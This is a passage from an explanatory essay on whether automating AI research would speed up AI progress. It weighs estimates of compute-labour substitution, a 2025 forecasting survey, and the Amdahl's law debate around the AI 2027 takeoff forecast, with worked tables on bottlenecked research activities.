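AutomatedCorp would gain little only if extra labour stopped helping at about today's mix of labour and computing power. That would be a surprising coincidence, because the computing power used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have kept finding uses for it.

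Critics reply that SlowCorp would fail partly because today's methods don't suit its constraints. The main phase of training ordinarily takes longer than SlowCorp's entire week. A company that had always worked under these constraints would have developed shorter runs and automated more of its experiments, so it would lose less, and the gain from reversing the change might also be smaller. AutomatedCorp's many researchers might also get in each other's way, for instance if a thousand research groups made the same 20 discoveries 50 times each. One critic thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one.

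The argument is better evidence that labour still matters than it is for the figure of 20. That figure depends on a guess about SlowCorp, a company even harder to imagine than an automated one. The median estimate among Forethought's interviewees was only 3.3, using each person's answer for the shortest period they considered, although their scenario involved less labour than AutomatedCorp has and weaker researchers.

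### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected or estimated wages, staff numbers and computing costs for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Then they checked how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

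The first calculation gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean labour could replace computing power very well. The second gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The calculations disagree because the first counts computing power and the second counts experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Suppose wages stay constant, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and the biggest runs become 100 times larger, and the company responds by using 100 times as much computing per researcher. In the first calculation, the relative price of computing falls tenfold and computing per researcher rises a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 2. In the second, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much, because it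 needs 100 times as much computing at a tenth of the price. The number of such experiments per researcher doesn't change, so the elasticity is 0.

The choice between the calculations therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which the interviewees also disagreed about. The data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The elasticity wouldn't be affected if the true fraction were different but constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

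Whitfill and Wu report similar results when they left out some years or studied DeepMind alone. But when they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, so even the more optimistic calculation would then imply a limit, though a very distant one. Both are also co-authors of Cunningham and colleagues' later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

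An elasticity of 1 wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration either. Ho and Whitfill estimate how much AI software improves when research input doubles. If computing power makes up two thirds of that input and stays fixed, doubling labour raises the input by only 26%. All their estimates then fall below the level at which AI improving AI would make progress keep accelerating. Automation could still cause a large jump in the pace, but the pace would then decline. They add that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

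Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* predicts faster progress in the first year. It simulates full automation with constant computing power and concludes that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times. It doesn't expect progress to be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

Experiments inside companies could produce better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well, and note that companies could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more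 progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and computing power are poor substitutes for each other.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether AI progress would triple in speed. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

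The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly. They thought improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate, which fits the view of Forethought's interviewees that such work needs less computing power.

The participants also had to suppose that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median then rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. They would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a tripling was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

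These probabilities are hard to compare with the interviews, because a forecaster could doubt that AI would automate research before 2029 and still expect an enormous speedup once it did. METR also warns that the sample was small, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some may have understood the terms differently.

METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes the superforecasters' 8% look somewhat low. But the finding is about benchmark scores at one company, compared with a baseline of 2024 and 2025, so that doubling could still fall well short of the tripling in the survey.

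## The dispute over the activities that AI does not speed up

Like waiting for experiments, any labour that AI stays bad at could hold research back once AI does most of the work. A 2025 LessWrong post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, raised this objection to the forecast *AI 2027*. Two of the forecast's authors and Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments, and the post's author later withdrew part of the objection.

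The disputed numbers come from a supplement to the forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which defines four milestones for AI. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no additional computing power, and how many times faster AI software would improve with the help of AI at each milestone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Years to the next milestone, people alone | Pace of software progress | Old-speed work allowed per 40-hour week |
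|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best coder and 30 times faster | About 4 | 5× | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, 30 times faster | 19 | 25× | 1.6 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 95 | 250× | 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any person | | 2,000× | 72 seconds |

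The last column uses Amdahl's law to show how much of the old week's work could stay at its old speed if everything else took no time and the pace of progress rose in line with researcher speedup. People alone would need more than a century to pass all the milestones, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast with AI's help is about one year. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment, and they published a new model in December 2025.

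### Ten activities out of 200

The post's author argues that AI research involves much more than designing, running and analysing experiments. People also collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs, test models for safety, and try out new models to get a feel for them. The list will probably grow, because training a model for legal analysis may take different data and experts than training one for business planning. AI will be bad at some of these activities for a long time, and those will limit how fast research goes. For example, if it's hard to judge a model's answers to subjective questions, a company can't improve those answers quickly, no matter how fast it writes code.

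The author adds that Amdahl's law is often a problem even for engineers who only want to make a system twice as fast. The author therefore argues that a forecast of a 2,000-fold speedup assumes everything will go right.

In an example from a comment in the thread, AI R&D consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

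That limit applies when the other 190 activities take no time. The next table shows an invented case in which some activities speed up only moderately.

| Share of old hours | Speedup | Hours before | Hours after | Share of new hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100× | 30 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 20% | 5× | 8 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 5% | 1× | 2 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Total | about 10× | 40 | 3.9 | 100% |

If the 5% of work that AI does not speed up were the only limit, research could go 20 times as fast. The work that AI makes only five times as fast lowers that to roughly 10 times, so activities where AI helps a fair amount can limit research nearly as much as those where it doesn't help at all.

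Another commenter thought Amdahl's law might favour AI. Suppose people do 200 activities in parallel, of which 199 take a year each and one, which people are very bad at, takes 100 years. An AI that is half as good as people at some of the 199 but 100 times better at the slow one would finish in two years instead of 100. The arithmetic is right, but the argument only works if a single indivisible activity takes up nearly all the time. A reply pointed out that AI research isn't like that, and none of the time-use studies found an activity that dominant.

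### An AI that does the whole job

Greenblatt mainly replied that no such activities remain at the later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best human researchers at their whole job. If research is held back because AI still can't design a good evaluation, nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher yet.

This contradicts the assumption that some activities keep their old speed. If AI is only as good as people at the ten leftover activities but does them 30 times faster, the limit in the 200-activity example rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compares this with pure mathematics, which also involves many different tasks. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. He thinks any limit after full automation must come from experiment compute. Kokotajlo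 and Lifland also expect compute to matter, which is largely why they forecast that 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast would make research only 25 times as fast.

The reply works for full automation but not for partial automation. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts it. The original post had taken "AI researcher" to mean only what people with that job title do. Its author no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress once AI reached each milestone, but might now expect the milestones to take longer because covering more activities makes them harder to reach. Activities not yet automated would then delay full automation instead of limiting the speedup after it.

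Greenblatt himself makes an exception for vision and physical tasks. Another commenter listed physical work behind a large training run, such as laying network cables, replacing failed parts, and testing whether the machines can handle the heat and power. If such work made up 1% of the labour and stayed at its old speed, research could again speed up by at most a factor of 100.

The longer AI stays much better at some activities than others, the more the objection matters. Lifland expects this period to be fairly short. In a coding project that takes a person months, much of the intermediate work is as hard to check as other research, even though coding seems easy to automate because tests can check the result. He therefore expects AI to master such projects only shortly before it masters less tidy work. The two unpublished projects described earlier are some evidence against him, because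 the agents did all the engineering but couldn't tell when their evidence was too weak. However, those runs lasted days, so they don't test his claim about much longer coding projects.

A commenter on the follow-up also offered a version of the slow-corporations argument described earlier, from Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. The post's author found it helpful but was still worried about activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. The worry is reasonable, because slowing an activity down adds more time than speeding it up by the same factor saves. If an activity takes 10% of the hours, making it ten times slower nearly doubles the total, while making it ten times faster saves only 9%.

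### Moving people to the slow work

When coding takes almost no time, a company can move its programmers to whatever is still slow. Amdahl's law already assumes this, so the move does not get around the law. In the invented case above, the old week's work takes 3.9 hours. To do ten times as much research in a full week, the researcher has to spend about 20 hours on the activity that used to take two.

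A team of specialists might speed up even less. Suppose programmers do 45% of a team's work and other people do the rest. If coding takes no time but the programmers can't do anything else, the team completes no more projects than before, because the other people's work still takes as long. If the programmers can learn that work, the team becomes 1.8 times as fast.

Sceptics sometimes add to the formula the assumption that everyone stays in their old job, and moving people therefore removes only that assumption. With partial automation, moving people gets a company up to Amdahl's limit but not past it. With full automation, AI copies can take on whichever activities need them, which shortens a project as long as they can divide the slow work among themselves.

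A company can get past the limit by training AI to do the slow activity. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Paleka argues that AI companies are well placed to do this, because they know their own bottlenecks and can train models on records of their researchers' work. But Paleka adds that the companies are already trying very hard to automate AI research, so they have probably already made the easy gains. An activity that stays slow despite this effort is probably hard to automate.

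### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law, the "weak links" model, in which a product depends on several stages and the least improved stage limits output.

Suppose stage i originally took a share sᵢ of the hours and now works aᵢ times as fast. If it gets a share hᵢ of the hours today, its output has grown by a factor of

xᵢ = aᵢ × hᵢ ÷ sᵢ

In the strictest version of the model, total output grows only as much as the smallest xᵢ. If everyone keeps their old job, hᵢ equals sᵢ, and the speedup is just the smallest aᵢ. If people can move freely, they do best by evening out the stages until every xᵢ has the same value X. Stage i then needs a share X × sᵢ ÷ aᵢ of the hours. These shares have to add up to 1, so

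X = 1 ÷ (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + sₙ/aₙ)

which is Amdahl's law. The law is therefore the special case in which people can move between stages but the stages can't replace each other.

In milder versions, a surplus from one stage partly makes up for a shortage from another. The next table shows how much this matters when four stages originally took equal time and AI makes three of them ten times as fast but doesn't help with the fourth.

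| How the stages combine | Speedup |
|---|---|
| No substitution, and people keep their old jobs | 1× |
| No substitution, and people move freely (Amdahl's law) | 3.1× |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and people move freely | 4.2× |
| The stages' productivities multiply | 1,000× |

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide science into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing) and multiply the productivity of each to get the overall productivity. They stress that a bottleneck in any stage lowers the total. But in a product, a large enough improvement in one stage can always make up for low productivity in another, so a weak stage doesn't put a ceiling on overall productivity.

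They also summarise recent work by the economist Chad Jones in which the gains do have a ceiling. Even unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) is 1.5. In a related model by Jones and Tonetti, automation raises output only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% after 40, because people still do the tasks that improve most slowly. These models describe the whole economy, where much of the work is physical, so they don't show how much of AI research would stay slow.

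### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own answer to the objection, which the post quotes, is closer to the last row of the table. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to two. But if AI also chooses the experiments so well that a third as many are enough for the same progress, carrying them out takes only a sixth of the original time, and the limit rises to six.

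On this view, the amount of work is not fixed, because research can require fewer experiments. This holds for both partial and full automation, since it doesn't matter who carries out the remaining experiments. But running fewer experiments only reduces the activities that grow with the number of experiments. A company that needs fewer experiments to build a model may still need just as many safety tests before releasing it.

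The post's author objects that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each activity, and that AI will probably be able to carry out experiments long before it can choose them well. Lifland disagrees about the delay and sees early signs of research judgment in AI. The prediction tests described earlier support him a little, but choosing between two ideas with 77% accuracy cut the time by only about a fifth.

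The forecast for the superhuman coder depends heavily on gains of this kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's law alone, that would make research five times as fast only if coding took about 81% of researchers' time, far more than the time-use studies found. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead reach their fivefold estimate by multiplying other gains.

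| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Speedup |
|---|---|
| The most important project can use all the processors, which no longer sit idle while people write code | 1.5–3× |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2× |
| Less computing wasted on bugs and failing runs | 1.2–2× |
| Experiments that test more things at once | 1.1–1.5× |
| All copies of the AI share the same blind spots | 0.8–1× |

Multiplied together, these effects give 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. If every effect were at the bottom of its range, the result would be 1.9. The same method gives 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They chose 25 instead, based mostly on surveys of researchers, and they accept that the method's high result here is a reason to lower the figure of 5 as well. The effects are plausible, but multiplying them may count some savings twice.

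After full automation, better choices could matter much more. Greenblatt guesses that much better research judgment and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of computing over 100 times as useful. He reasons that the best employee at an AI company probably uses computing ten times as well as the median one. An AI two such tenfold steps ahead of the best employee would use it 100 times as well as that employee.

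The result is sensitive to the starting figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was a factor of 6.25, and extrapolating from it in the same way gives 39. Nobody knows whether either trend continues beyond the best people.

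### Work that no list contains

Applying Amdahl's law requires a list of the activities. The post's author wanted a full list of what goes into building a new model, and Epoch AI's list of research tasks has since covered much of that. Paleka argues that a large research project also contains a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category. More importantly, research depends on taste, generating ideas, and other abilities that nobody quite knows how to train.

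Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 85 spent on tasks on a list and 15 on things like noticing that two results together make a planned experiment pointless. If AI did every listed task instantly, the project would look fully automated according to the list, but it would still take 15 hours, making it only 6.7 times as fast. Automatic time tracking might not identify those 15 hours either, because it would assign them to whatever was on the researcher's screen.

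Paleka still expects large gains from partial automation. AI can help by writing code from instructions, running experiments, looking for bugs and watching for anomalies. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time and are easier to train AI to do. A company could therefore speed up considerably while its AI was still bad at doing research alone. Dark matter has more effect on how soon full automation arrives and how large the speedup can get before then.

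### How to tell whether a leftover activity is the limit

The post suggests recording what share of research tasks AI makes 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times as fast. Large gains on the same few tasks, with people supervising as much as ever, would suggest that the activities AI doesn't speed up are holding research back, while modest gains on a steadily growing range of tasks would suggest that they aren't.

Measuring changes in how researchers spend their time would also help settle the dispute. Kwa describes two opposite explanations for the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If code can't easily replace other work, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, and researchers have moved their time to other bottlenecks, making them 2.75 times as fast overall. If code replaces other work very easily, coding has sped up much less, and researchers now spend almost all their time on it. Assuming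 coding originally took half their time, Kwa's formula implies that it now takes about 17% in the first case and 95% in the second, a difference that time tracking could easily detect.

If research speeds up less than expected, the shortfall could reveal work that no list of tasks includes. For example, if the listed tasks imply that research should go five times as fast but it goes only 2.5 times as fast, it takes 40% of the old hours instead of the expected 20%. Either the list leaves out tasks that took a quarter of the old hours and still take just as long, or AI speeds up the listed tasks less than people thought.

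The strongest evidence about which activity limits research would come from changing one activity at a time. In the invented case with a tenfold speedup, making the fastest 75% of the work ten times faster again raises the overall speedup only from 10.3 to 11.0, while doubling the speed of the 5% that AI does not speed up raises it to 13.8. If a company completed hardly any more projects after getting a much better coding model, but many more after assigning extra people to a slow activity, that activity would be the limit. Human code review at Anthropic is a plausible candidate, but to show that it is the limit, faster review would have to lead to more research results, not just more merged code.
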